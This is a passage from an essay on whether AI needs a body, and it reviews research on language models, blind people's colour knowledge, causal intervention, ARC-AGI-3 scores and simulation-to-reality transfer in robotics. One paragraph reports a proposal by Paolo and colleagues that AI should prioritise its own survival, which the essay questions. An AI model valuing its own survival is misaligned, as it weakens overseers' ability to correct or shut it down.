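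One of Goertzel's examples shows why he wanted all three. If Ben gives Izabela a ball, she has it and he doesn't, but if he gives her a cold, he may still have it. Programmers could write a rule about solid objects, but then they would need more rules for the exceptions. In 2004 the Cyc database contained over a million common-sense statements, including 14 meanings of "in", and Goertzel thought it still fell well short of what a small child knows. He wanted to give an AI a rough rule in words and let it learn the refinements from experience, which is easier than learning everything from scratch.

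He also thought a body would be good training for other abilities. Controlling a body towards several goals at once is practice for planning, and keeping track of one's physical self is practice for thinking about one's own mind. These benefits are plausible, but an AI would get them only if such skills transferred to other tasks. Someone who rejects general intelligence on the grounds that skills don't transfer can't use this argument.

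Goertzel expected teaching by conversation alone to be "very, very painfully slow", and he thought trying to create an AGI with no body would be foolish. He also thought learning from ordinary text was circular, because an AI needed common sense to understand language and needed to understand language to get common sense from the text. He hoped to solve this by writing out common sense in simple English. Language models got a long way without this, by learning about words and the things they describe at the same time. So he probably underestimated what a system could learn from text, though his case for combining different sources doesn't depend on text being useless. He foresaw a difficulty with his own plan, because what an AI learned by looking might not match what it learned from words.

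### Bennett on software and hardware

In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, Bennett (2023) argues that software has no intelligence of its own. What a program does depends on the machine that interprets it, so he thinks claims about how well software performs by itself are subjective. He says AI researchers often repeat Descartes's mistake of separating mind from body, with software as the mind and hardware as the body, and calls this computational dualism.

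His main example is AIXI, the theoretical agent whose score depends on the choice of reference machine. There are more ordinary examples too. A program written for one kind of chip may do nothing on another, and a self-driving program that works well on a fast computer may brake too late on a slow one.

Bennett therefore describes an agent as part of its environment. He starts with an "abstraction layer", a limited set of facts that a particular system can embody, and defines tasks within it. He argues that an agent learns best if it chooses a rule that fits its examples and excludes as little else as possible. How well this works depends on the layer and the task, so better hardware can make better rules available. He concludes that AGI will be safer but more limited than people have supposed.

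This is a kind of embodiment, but it doesn't require a robot. One of Bennett's examples of an abstraction layer is a single computer, so every running program has a body in this sense, including a language model in a data centre. He has a good objection to the claim that a piece of software would be superintelligent on any machine, but it doesn't apply to the claim that a program is very capable on the computers it actually runs on.

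### If general intelligence is real

If general intelligence is real, however, whether AI needs a body depends on how that intelligence develops. It may develop only when a creature has to control a body in a complicated world, or it may also develop through predicting text, playing games and writing programs.

If general intelligence develops only in a body, even an AI that only proves theorems might need to have had one. The task-relative view makes it hard to defend the claim that every AI must have a body, because it gives no reason why proving theorems should require physical experience. That claim therefore fits better with general intelligence being real. But if general intelligence can develop without a body, an AI that has it might learn to fold laundry with very little practice, because so much of what it already knew would help. So the existence of general intelligence doesn't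 settle whether AI needs a body either.

Some arguments for contact with the world hold whether intelligence is general or task-relative. A machine needs moving parts to fold a shirt, and no mind can deduce a fact that isn't implied by what it knows. It is also often easier to find out what causes what by changing something than by watching. Some sort of interaction is enough for that, and sometimes so is a record of other people's experiments.

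The world also keeps changing, so an AI that stopped learning last year won't know about a new road, disease or product, however intelligent it is. Paolo and colleagues therefore have good reason to call for AI that keeps learning from the real world, including from people. But a system could do a lot of this learning through cameras, messages and the internet. They also want such AI to prioritize its own survival, because they think this would teach it the value of truth. But false beliefs make most goals harder to achieve, so an AI could learn to avoid them without caring whether it survived. The truth of their claim about survival also doesn't depend on whether general intelligence is real.

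## How much of the world can be learned without a body

An AI may not know something about the physical world because its training data didn't contain the information, or because it failed to learn it from the data. Better training on the same data could correct only a failure to learn. Missing knowledge alone therefore doesn't show that an AI needs a body, though people often conclude that it does.

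One way to tell which has happened is to ask whether two different worlds would have produced exactly the same data. Suppose a learner has read a million recipes that mention a pinch of salt but give no clue to its weight. The recipes would be the same whether a pinch weighed a quarter of a gram or half a gram, so the learner can't work out the weight from them. But it could still learn the weight without a body, from a single sentence on a cookery forum.

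In principle, text could contain almost anything people can record. A video file, for example, is a long string of numbers that somebody could print in a book. The useful question is therefore how much a system can learn from the text people actually write, which leaves out much of what everyone already knows.

### Rating flowers and justice

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested how closely language models' ideas of everyday things resemble people's. They asked four models to rate 4,442 English words that people had already rated in two surveys, one with 829 participants and the other with 3,500. Seven of the rated features had no direct connection with the senses or movement, such as how exciting or pleasant something is. Six concerned the senses and five concerned parts of the body, such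 as how much people experience a flower through their hands. The models kept replying to such questions that they had no body, so the researchers asked instead how much "human beings" experience each thing.

The researchers then checked whether a model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with each other. They found no good evidence of lower agreement in 16 of 28 comparisons on features unrelated to the senses, but in only 4 of 24 on the senses and 2 of 20 on movement. All six of the sensory and movement cases involved GPT-4.

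GPT-4 and Google's Gemini learned from images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM learned only from text. GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on features that people associate with sight. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), an earlier version of the study, reported that GPT-4's ratings of visual experience correlated with people's at 0.76, against 0.27 for GPT-3.5. A feature's association with sight accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in GPT-4's improvement, but only 26 per cent of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM. Images probably helped, but the models also differed in ways that the companies haven't disclosed.

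Xu and colleagues suggest two reasons why the models did worst on movement. People may seldom describe their movements in writing, or knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body. If the first reason is correct, training on more descriptions of movement should help.

Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, trained GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, on people's sensorimotor ratings of 2,358 English words. They then tested on a separate set whether the model related words to one another as people do, for example by putting "thunder" closer to "drum" than to "velvet". The correlation with the human pattern rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings instead raised the English correlation to 0.58. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, yet they also improved the model's match with the human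 pattern for movement, from 0.11 to 0.35.

The English training data contained only about 26,000 numbers and no ratings for the new words, so the model must have drawn on what it already knew about those words. It apparently knew more about the senses than its original answers suggested. But it may mainly have learned how people use a rating scale. When the researchers trained it on questions and answers about the senses, its ratings barely improved. The ratings it learned from also came from people with bodies.

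GPT-4o mini can process images, yet before the extra training its visual ratings correlated at −0.08 with people's. So a model can do badly on this kind of test for reasons other than a lack of exposure to images.

The newest models still differ from people when nobody tells them which features to consider. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to list four properties or situations that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns, such as "justice". People had done the same task in an earlier experiment. The researchers sorted the answers into four categories (the senses and movement, feelings and inner states, social life, and associations between words) and compared how much models and people used each category for the same nouns. The best model had an average correlation of 0.37 with people,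 while two groups of people would have a correlation of about 0.97. The models mentioned feelings less often than people did and relied more on word associations.

When the researchers asked the same models to rate 751 nouns on 14 stated features, the best correlation with human ratings was 0.76, compared with about 0.89 between people. Larger models were better at rating but not reliably better at free listing. The researchers also found patterns of activity inside some models that corresponded to sensory and social features, and strengthening a pattern made a model list more properties of that kind. So the models had much of the information but didn't use it as people do when describing a word. Some of the difference could be stylistic, because developers train models to give tidy, informative answers, while a person who hears "justice" might mention a row with their landlord.

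These studies measure how much a model resembles people, which isn't quite the same as how much it has learned about the world. A model could predict that people associate "football" with their feet without being able to work out where a ball will go. It could also rate words differently from people and still give good advice about growing roses. The studies do show that the models of 2023 hadn't learned to describe the senses as people do, and that some of the information they needed was available to them.

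Xu and colleagues suggest that text is an inefficient way to learn what people learn through their senses. They accept that a system with enough text might acquire knowledge that people get from several senses. But a child learns what a flower smells like by smelling one, while GPT-3's training text, by an estimate they mention, would take a person 20,000 years to read.

### What blind people know about colour

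People blind from birth are a natural comparison, because no other sense detects colour and they must learn about it largely from what others say. Yet *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, reports that many blind people know that red is closer to orange than to green and that colours form a circle, and that they can reason about what gives things their colours.

*Adjectives improve color perception in visually impaired people through multisensory stimulation* reports that blind and sighted people understand the colours of bananas and stop signs more similarly than those of manufactured objects whose colour has no function. This makes sense if people learn about colour partly through explanations. Someone who knows that a stop sign has to catch a driver's eye can understand why every stop sign should be the same colour, but can't work out a mug's colour from its purpose.

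Some associations that seem to come from sight also appear in blind people. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people blind from an early age judged red to be heavier than yellow, as sighted people do, although the effect was weaker. Language may therefore transmit part of such an association, and sight may add to it.

Blind people's knowledge of appearance has gaps too. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People’s Conceptual Representations* describes a study by Kim and colleagues in which blind and sighted participants agreed that elephants and rhinos are larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted ones judged bears to be larger than cows. In another study, most blind participants could name the colours of fruit and vegetables but didn't use colour to sort them into groups. This is a little like the language models that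 could rate nouns on stated features but, when listing whatever came to mind, didn't draw on such features as people do.

However, blind people still learn through their bodies. They can feel the shape of a banana, hear a car stop and walk round a room. When somebody tells them that ripe bananas are yellow, they already know what a banana is from handling one. A language model may have nothing outside language to connect the words to. Blind children also learn to talk from parents who hand them things and answer their questions.

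The brains of people born blind also adapt. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* notes that the part of their brain that usually handles vision responds to language, which may give them extra capacity for understanding complicated sentences. So studies of blind people show that language can convey a good deal about a missing sense to someone who has the others. They don't show how much it would convey to a learner with no senses at all, though such a learner would have the advantage of reading vastly more than any person hears.

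### Maps made from words

Knowledge of geography is easier to check than knowledge of smells, because every place has a latitude and longitude. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tested whether Llama 2, a family of language models trained only on text, represents where places are. They ran the names of nearly 40,000 places through a model and recorded the numbers that each name produced inside it. Using most of the places, they fitted a formula to predict map coordinates from these numbers, a method called probing, and then tested it on the rest. For the largest model, the formula accounted for 91 per cent of the variance in the coordinates of the remaining places. The figure was only 36 per cent for places within New York City, many of which few people write about.

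A model that knew only which country each place was in could still do well on this test, because the formula could learn where the countries are and put every Spanish town in the middle of Spain. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore left out one country at a time when fitting the formula. They measured the error for each place as the share of other places whose predictions landed closer to its true position than its own prediction did. The average error rose from 7 per cent to 16 per cent, but guessing would have given 50 per cent. The formula tended to place the missing country in roughly the right direction but the wrong position. They took this as weak evidence that the model itself represented location, and didn't claim that it could predict how anything would move or change.

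*More than Correlation* (2023) found similar maps in two other language models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, and suggested that they might be even more conclusive evidence of a world model. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this. It probed static word vectors, which represent each word as one fixed list of numbers calculated from the words it tends to appear near. These vectors can't reason or simulate anything, yet they also contain information about where places are. The vectors for many ordinary words were more similar to those for places further in a particular direction, such as north or east, with correlations of up to 0.45. This is presumably because people write about fjords, for example, more often in connection with Norway than Kenya.

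If simple statistics about neighbouring words reveal roughly where places are, that is a good reason not to treat a map found by probing a model as proof of a world model. But it also strengthens the case for learning from text, because ordinary writing must then contain a lot of geography that nobody set out to put there.

### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

A system can also predict something very well without learning the principle behind it. Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained this with a law of gravity that also applied to many other things. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a neural network would get from prediction to explanation in the same way. They trained it on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions until it could predict the next position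 almost perfectly, even in solar systems it hadn't seen.

They then gave the network a little more training to predict the force on each planet. Its predictions were badly wrong, though the task should have been easy if it had been using something like Newton's law. When the researchers searched for formulas that fitted its answers, they got a different and absurd formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one formula, the force depended on the mass of only one body and not on distance.

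They found something similar with the board game Othello. Networks trained to predict moves chose legal ones more than 99 per cent of the time. But when the researchers trained one to reproduce the position on the board, it often got some pieces wrong while still getting the set of legal moves right. The network had learned enough about the board to predict moves, which didn't require getting every piece right.

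Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, got a better result by changing the network, without giving it a body. The original network treated each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, so before training it did not represent neighbouring positions as any more alike than distant ones. They gave their network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They also added small random errors to the positions it trained on, so that it would learn to recover from its own mistakes.

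These changes made it better at predicting orbits, but what it learned still looked more like Kepler's ellipses. To get something more like Newton's law, Liu and colleagues let the network see only the last two positions. Those are enough, because over a short time step,

next position ≈ 2 × present position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

For example, a planet that moves along a line from 8 to 10 in one time step would reach 12 in the next if no force acted on it. If gravity gives it an acceleration of −0.5 and the time step is 1, it reaches about 11.5 instead. With only two positions as input, the network had no long stretch of curve to continue, so it had to compute something like the pull of gravity. A simple formula could then recover the force from the network's internal numbers, accounting for 99.9 per cent of the variance. When the network was given 100 positions,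 the figure for force was about 90 per cent, but a simple formula could recover the dimensions of the elliptical orbit almost perfectly.

The positions therefore contained the information about gravity, and a network without a body could extract it once it had a suitable inductive bias. But Liu and colleagues knew which law they were looking for and chose a restriction that suited it, whereas a general-purpose learner has to find a suitable bias without knowing the answer beforehand. The network given a longer run of positions predicted orbits more accurately, so anyone who cared only about prediction would have chosen it, even though it didn't find the law.

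Language models have read Newton's law many times, so their problem is different: they can state a law but don't always recognise a situation in which it applies. Vafa and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions of a planet at 450 moments and the strength of the force at ten of them, without saying that these numbers were forces. The models had to fill in the rest, and they did so poorly for most of the five solar systems. This was a small test of models from 2025, and a person might not have guessed that the numbers were forces either.

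### Learning physics by watching

Video shows much that people seldom write down, such as how a poured liquid spreads or a row of dominoes falls. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025) introduced Physics-IQ, a test of how much of this the models learn. The test gives a model the beginning of a video of a real physical experiment and compares the model's continuation with what actually happened. The experiments involve solid objects, fluids, light, magnetism and heat. The paper found that the models of early 2025 had little physical understanding, and that a realistic-looking video was not evidence of it. But the models got some experiments right, and the paper concluded that a system may be able to learn certain physical principles from observation alone.

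The scores depend partly on the quality of the test, however. In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) found faults in the test, revised 57.6 per cent of its samples and improved 34.8 per cent of its written prompts. When they compared six models on the old and new versions, the rankings had a correlation of 0.46, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. If no models tied, roughly four of the 15 possible pairs changed places. A small difference between two models on the original test may therefore have reflected the prompts more than the models' grasp of physics.

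The video a model generates can also be a poor measure of what it knows. A model might understand that a vase will break when it hits the floor but draw the pieces in the wrong places, as any person would. Another might show a ball rolling correctly because it has seen thousands of similar balls, but get the motion wrong when the floor is ice. A fairer test would include questions with definite answers, such as on which of two ramps a ball will reach the bottom first, and would change one condition at a time.

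Some things are missing from a video. If two identical-looking boxes sit on a shelf, one empty and the other full of lead, a recording won't show which is heavier. A recording of someone lifting them probably will, because people lean back and bend their knees when they lift something heavy. So a learner that only watches can learn about weight only when someone happens to do something on camera that reveals it.

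### The kittens on the carousel

Held and Hein's kitten experiment is the best-known evidence that watching isn't enough. Kittens that moved a carousel themselves learned to put out their paws when a surface came towards them and to avoid an apparent drop, while those that only rode in it did neither reliably.

All these tests measured the use of sight to guide movement. It isn't very surprising that a kitten needs to move while looking to learn that, and the experiment provides much less evidence about whether an animal must move to learn what things look like or how they behave. The passive kittens also recovered, behaving normally after a couple of days of moving freely in a lighted room.

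The passive kitten may also have paid less attention, because nothing it saw depended on anything it did. The psychologist Richard Walk and his colleagues later reported that kittens which couldn't move freely still learned to judge depth if they had something interesting to watch, such as moving toys. If so, acting helps partly by making an animal attend to what matters. A designer might be able to give a machine the same benefit in another way, for example by having it concentrate on the parts of a video it predicts badly.

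### What changing something can reveal

Acting does have one advantage over watching that doesn't depend on attention. Suppose a learner watches a room for 100 evenings. The lamp is on for 50 of them, and the fan is on for 45 of those evenings and 5 of the others. Perhaps the lamp's switch also sends power to the fan through a wire that doesn't always work, or perhaps the person who lives there usually turns both on when they get home. The learner could watch for another thousand evenings, see the same pattern, and still not know which explanation is right.

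Now suppose the learner turns the lamp on or off each evening by tossing a coin.

| | Fan on when the lamp happens to be on | Fan on when a coin toss turns the lamp on |
|---|---|---|
| **The switch also powers the fan** | 90% | 90% |
| **The resident turns both on** | 90% | 50% |

If the resident is responsible, the coin toss is unrelated to whether they are at home, so the fan is on half the time whether the lamp is on or off. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for this difference. P(fan on | lamp on) is the chance of finding the fan on when the lamp is on, and P(fan on | do(lamp on)) is the chance after somebody has turned the lamp on regardless of everything else. Only the second probability differs between the two worlds, so no amount of watching the lamp and the fan can tell them apart.

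A learner that sees a lamp and a fan on at the same times might be able to work out whether the lamp turns on the fan by watching more things. If it could also see when the resident was at home, it could compare the evenings they were home with the lamp on to those they were home with it off. If the fan was on equally often in both cases, the lamp probably wasn't responsible. This works only if nothing else affects both the lamp and the fan, which the learner would have to assume. It could also read a report by someone who had tried the switch. Scientific papers, repair manuals and forum complaints often describe what happened when people changed something, so a system that learns from text has access to the results of many experiments it never performed.

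A learner that does its own experiments has the advantage of choosing them. Suppose a machine has a dial with 1,000 settings and jams above one of them. A learner that controls the dial can try the middle setting, discard half of the range and repeat, which finds the highest safe setting in at most ten tries. A learner that watches someone else pick settings at random has to wait until it has seen both the highest safe setting and the one just above it, which takes 1,500 tries on average. Both learners can find the answer, but the one that only watches needs about 150 times as much data.

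None of this requires hands, since a program could turn the lamp or the dial through the internet.

### Experience without a body

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the AI researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that AI will need to learn much more from the results of its own actions. They think systems that learn from human data can match people at many things but can't easily discover what no person knows, and that good human data is running out. They want AI agents to act over long periods and judge success by what happens in their environment, such as whether a student passes an exam, and not only by whether a person thinks an answer looks good.

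AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that proves mathematical theorems, is a good example of learning from experience without a body. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated about 100 million more by trying steps and using a proof checker to find which ones worked. This kind of learning has advantages that most experience lacks, because the checker returns results almost immediately and a failed proof doesn't hurt anyone. An agent that wanted to learn which exercises help with back pain would have to wait weeks for each result, however fast its computers were.

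ARC-AGI, a well-known series of AI tests, has also moved from static puzzles to tasks that require a system to act. In the first two versions, which grew out of Chollet's work on measuring intelligence, a system saw a few examples of coloured grids changing according to a rule and had to apply the rule to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) announced that the third version would use hundreds of new interactive environments, in which a system would have to explore, plan, remember and work out the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) scores a system on how few actions it needs compared with people, so a system that tries everything until something works scores badly.

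The test doesn't involve a physical body or physical objects. The environments assume only simple knowledge that people have from an early age, such as the fact that objects persist.

People can solve all of the environments. When the test came out in March 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best score of the leading models, at 0.37 per cent. A revised version of the paper in April gave 0.50 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. *Claude Opus 5* (ARC Prize Foundation, July 2026) reported a score of 30.16 per cent. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in early September.

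On the same day, Astra also scored 99.9 per cent with a different harness, the software that shows the model what is happening and carries out its actions. This harness used OpenAI's own features for managing context, the information a model has in front of it as it works. The score rose by 37 points although the environments were the same, which suggests that some of Astra's difficulty with the standard harness came from losing track of what it had already tried, rather than from being unable to work out the rules. The foundation uses the standard harness to compare models from different companies. Astra's score with it, 62.7 per cent, is the right figure for a comparison with Opus 5, because a harness like OpenAI's might have helped Opus 5 too.

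Within six months, it had become hard to maintain that systems without bodies can't explore a strange environment and learn how it works, though that had been a reasonable reading of the scores in March. This supports Ma and Narayanan's view that interaction can be enough without a physical body, at least for environments of this sort. But developers knew about the test and may have trained their models on similar games. The ARC-AGI-3 paper warns that training data had increasingly targeted the puzzles in earlier versions of the test.

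The ARC-AGI-3 environments also leave out most of what makes physical objects difficult. A model can see everything relevant on the screen, the game waits while it thinks, and the same action in the same situation gives the same clear result. Someone washing a greasy glass, by contrast, has to notice it slipping and tighten their grip before it falls. A high score on ARC-AGI-3 is good evidence that a model can learn rules by acting, but it doesn't measure how well the model would handle physical objects.

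## Whether simulated worlds can stand in for the physical one

A simulation can include a glass that slips. It can also run thousands of robots at once, faster than real time, without breaking anything physical. If what the robots learn there also works in a real kitchen, then even an AI that has to learn by handling objects could do most of its learning without any real ones.

### How close a replica has to be

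Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, distinguish two gaps between simulation and reality. The reality gap is the difference between the environments themselves, in how things move and in what a robot's sensors report. For movement, they define it as

reality gap = average of D(T_sim(s, a), T_real(s, a))

Here s is a situation, a is an action, and T gives the probabilities of what happens next. D measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. The average covers the situations and actions that come up in the real world. The performance gap concerns one particular policy, the rule by which a robot chooses its actions:

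performance gap = |score in simulation − score in reality|

According to the survey, simulators can't match reality exactly, but they don't have to, because a policy can be robust to the differences. If a simulated floor is a little too slippery, a robot that learns to take careful steps on it will probably manage on a real floor too.

It makes sense to call a simulation a close replica for a task if a system that learns the task there can then do it well enough in the physical world. The survey instead describes the aim as making the performance gap as small as possible. That isn't quite right, because a robot that never moves would do equally badly in both places and have no gap. A robot that succeeds 90 per cent of the time in simulation and 80 per cent in reality is also better than one that succeeds 30 per cent of the time in both.

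By this standard, the same simulator can be close enough for one task and useless for another. Most robot simulators treat objects and the robot's own parts as perfectly rigid. Four-legged robots that learned in simulation have nevertheless walked over difficult ground, and drones that learned in simulation have beaten human champions at racing. But the assumption of rigidity fails for soft objects such as towels. Simulators also simplify contact between surfaces. Real materials give way under pressure and can stick one moment and slip the next, so a robot may drop things that it held securely in simulation.

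*Benchmarking the Sim-to-Real Gap in Cloth Manipulation* (Blanco-Mulero, Barbany and colleagues, 2023) tests four popular simulators against recordings of real cloth during a fast movement and a slow one, comparing their accuracy, computing time and stability. Many researchers already used such simulators to teach robots to handle cloth, but few had checked them against real data.

Other differences between simulation and the physical world are easier to overlook. A real robot's battery delivers less power as it drains or ages, and its joints wear out. Simulated people tend to follow set patterns, so a robot that learned among people who always step aside could have trouble in a real corridor.

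Some events are also chaotic, meaning that tiny differences at the start lead to very different results. No simulation can predict the exact gusts of wind that a drone will meet on a given day, but the drone only needs practice with gusts of the right kind. A simulator that gets the usual strength and timing of the gusts wrong is a bigger problem. Aljalbout and colleagues say that simulators often replace such disturbances with simple random noise, which leaves out how one disturbance is related to the next.

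A robot can also learn bad habits from a simulator's mistakes. If the simulator pushes a foot out too hard when it sinks slightly into the floor, a robot learning by trial and error may learn to bounce along this way, and then fall over on a real floor. More realism doesn't always improve transfer, though. *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* (Rizvi and Tomar, 2026) cites a 2021 study by Truong and colleagues in which lower-fidelity simulation led to better transfer in navigation. One possible reason is that a cruder simulation runs faster and so allows more practice.

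Anyone who claims that an AI must develop in the physical world "or a close replica" has to specify which tasks the replica is for. A replica for a general household robot is much harder to build than one for a racing drone, because it has to simulate towels, eggs, doors and children accurately enough for the robot's tasks. The developers may not know all of those tasks in advance, in which case they can't check the replica against each one.

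### Fitting the simulator or varying it

Engineers have three main ways to deal with the reality gap. The first, system identification, is to measure the real system and adjust the simulator to match. The second, domain randomisation, is to vary the simulator's settings during training so that the robot learns to cope with a range of worlds. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) distinguishes visual randomisation, which changes things like lighting and textures, from dynamics randomisation, which changes things like mass and friction. The third is to adapt the trained system afterwards with a small amount of real data, for example by adjusting the part that interprets camera images.

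Rizvi and Tomar compared fitting with varying on a simple problem: using a motor to swing a pendulum upright and keep it there. Instead of a real pendulum, they used a second simulator with hidden settings, so that they could repeat the experiment many times. The hidden pendulum had a mass of 2 and a length of 1.5, whereas an engineer would have assumed that both were 1. To estimate these values, the researchers had the motor push at random for some number of test runs, recorded the movement with noisy sensors, and looked for the mass and length that best predicted it. Then they trained a policy in simulation and tested it on the hidden pendulum. Scores closer to zero are better.

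| Test runs on the hidden pendulum | Settings used in training | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The assumed mass and length | −771 |
| 0 | The full range of plausible values | −749 |
| 5 | The fitted values | about −420 |
| 10 | The fitted values | −344 |
| 50 | The fitted values | −337 |

Ten test runs gave nearly all the improvement. Varying the settings over the full range made no clear difference, although the range included the true values. The researchers' explanation is that a single policy that must handle every plausible pendulum will be mediocre on any one of them. Once they had some measurements, varying the settings by up to 50 per cent around the fitted values worsened the scores by 165 to 198 points.

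The fitted simulator was still quite wrong after 50 runs, with the distance between its estimated values and the true ones falling only from 1.12 to 0.64. Errors in mass and length can partly cancel out, because a pendulum that is too heavy and too short may respond to a push much as the real one does. So a replica can be useful without being very accurate. Even the best policy fell short of ideal control, though, and a perfect fit might have helped further.

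Rizvi and Tomar point out that their test favoured fitting, because the training simulator used the same equations as the hidden one, so the right mass and length would have made it a perfect replica. A real robot has loose gears, delays and kinds of friction that no choice of mass and length can reproduce. They expect varying the settings to be more useful on a real robot. In their test, variation did help a policy that had no measurements when the hidden pendulum was further from the assumed one. The policies that trained on a wide range may also have needed more practice. Rizvi and Tomar recommend measuring whatever can be measured and using variation for the uncertainty that remains.

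Fitting a simulator requires some contact with the physical world, but an engineer with a scale and a ruler could have measured this pendulum without any test runs.

### Practising inside a learned world

Engineers write most simulators as sets of equations. A learned simulator is instead a neural network trained on recordings of a world to predict the next moment from the previous moments and an action. The network can then use its prediction and another action to predict the moment after that, and so on. This lets a person or an AI act inside the simulated world as if it were a game.

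*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, a system of this kind built at Google DeepMind and tested on the video game *Minecraft*. The goal was to find a diamond, which requires gathering materials and making progressively better tools. Experienced players take about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

Dreamer 4 learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human play. One part learned to compress each picture, and another learned to predict the next compressed picture from the earlier ones and the player's actions. The system then learned to imitate the players and to predict when they would complete a task. Finally, it practised inside its own predictions, and training made actions more likely if they turned out better than expected. It never acted in the real game until the researchers tested it.

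In 1,000 hour-long tests, it made a stone pickaxe more than 90 per cent of the time and an iron pickaxe 29 per cent of the time. It found a diamond in 0.7 per cent of the tests, or about seven. No earlier system had found one by learning only from recordings, though an earlier version of Dreamer had learned to find them by playing. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that every copy of that version found diamonds within 100 million steps in the game, but that counts discoveries over a whole period of training, so it isn't comparable with a success rate per test.

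The practice improved on imitation, and the improvement was larger for the harder steps. So a system can get better at a long task by acting in a replica that it learned from recordings of people playing the game. But those people had to act in the game, and the researchers gave Dreamer 4 the intermediate tasks in order, so it didn't have to work out the whole plan.

In a direct test of the replica, a person attempted 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall and riding a boat. They completed 14, compared with five in the best earlier *Minecraft* model tested. In that earlier model, placing a few blocks could make a large building appear. Dreamer 4's main weakness is its memory, which covers only the last 9.6 seconds, though that is at least six times as long as in the earlier models. If a player puts down a shovel and comes back a minute later, the system has no record of it. Objects in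 the player's inventory also sometimes became unclear or changed into something else.

Another experiment tested how much data about actions the model needed. The researchers trained it on all the video but gave it the players' mouse and keyboard actions for only 100 hours, about 4 per cent of the total. This gave 85 per cent of the benefit of having all the actions by one measure of how closely the predicted pictures matched the real ones, and the full benefit by another. In a separate test, they supplied actions only for the game's ordinary landscape, and the model still got at least three-quarters of the benefit in two strange regions where it had only watched. So it learned most of what it knew about the world by watching, and needed relatively few examples to learn what the controls do.

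*Minecraft* is a computer program with fixed rules and blocks that are all the same size, so it is much easier to copy than a kitchen. Hafner and colleagues also trained their model on videos of a robot. People could steer a simulated arm to flip a bowl or move a towel, but this demonstration did not measure whether a real robot could learn from the model.

A learned simulator also has to fill in whatever its recordings don't show, such as which of two identical-looking boxes is heavier. An agent can lift both in the simulation and get an answer, but that answer may be wrong for the real boxes. This was less of a problem for the drones that beat human champions, because their simulator already contained the laws of flight and they only had to learn to use them well. A simulated laboratory would be much less useful for testing a new anti-rust coating, because its makers wouldn't know how well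 the coating works.

### From internet video to a robot arm

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that learns from video and then from recordings of a physical robot. The model uses the architecture that LeCun, a co-author, favours for world models. The researchers first trained it on more than a million hours of internet video, from which it learned to predict summaries of missing parts. They then added less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, along with the arm's position at each moment, so that the model could learn what the arm's movements do.

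The system plans as LeCun proposes, by trying out movements inside its model, with a picture of the desired result as its goal. It makes only the first movement of the best sequence, then looks again and replans. The researchers tested it without further training on robot arms in two laboratories that weren't in the training data, and compared it with Octo, a model that learns by imitating recorded robot movements. Each figure below is an average over both laboratories, with ten attempts in each.

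| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Move the hand to a given place | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and put it somewhere | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and put it somewhere | 65% | 10% |

Octo started with more than a million robot recordings, compared with about 23,000 for V-JEPA 2, so V-JEPA 2's large amount of ordinary video may have made up for having much less robot data. The comparison can't establish this, because the two systems also differ in design and the number of attempts was small. V-JEPA 2 also picked up and moved a box more often than it succeeded at just grasping one, which suggests that the success rates depend heavily on the details of each test.

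The researchers also gave the system a good deal of help. For tasks that involved putting an object down, they gave it pictures of two intermediate stages as well as the final one. They also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well. The system took 16 seconds to choose each movement, so the 18 steps of picking up an object and putting it down took nearly five minutes. The arm stayed still while the system chose, which works for a cup on a table, but the greasy glass would fall during the pause.

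Fellous and colleagues, by contrast, want a system with a body to respond in real time with good-enough solutions rather than take a long time to find the best one. For this work, they recommend building realistic simulated bodies in realistic simulated worlds.

V-JEPA 2's results, from 2025, cover only a few simple tabletop tasks. *Physical AI* (2026), a long overview from Shanghai AI Laboratory, says that researchers still don't agree on what the field is or what its core challenges are. It treats moving from narrow automation to more general robots as a goal not yet reached, and gives particular attention to reliability, long-term use and transfer from simulation. An 80 per cent success rate would be impressive in a laboratory, but too low for most people to want the robot doing their household chores.

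### An agent that learned from video games

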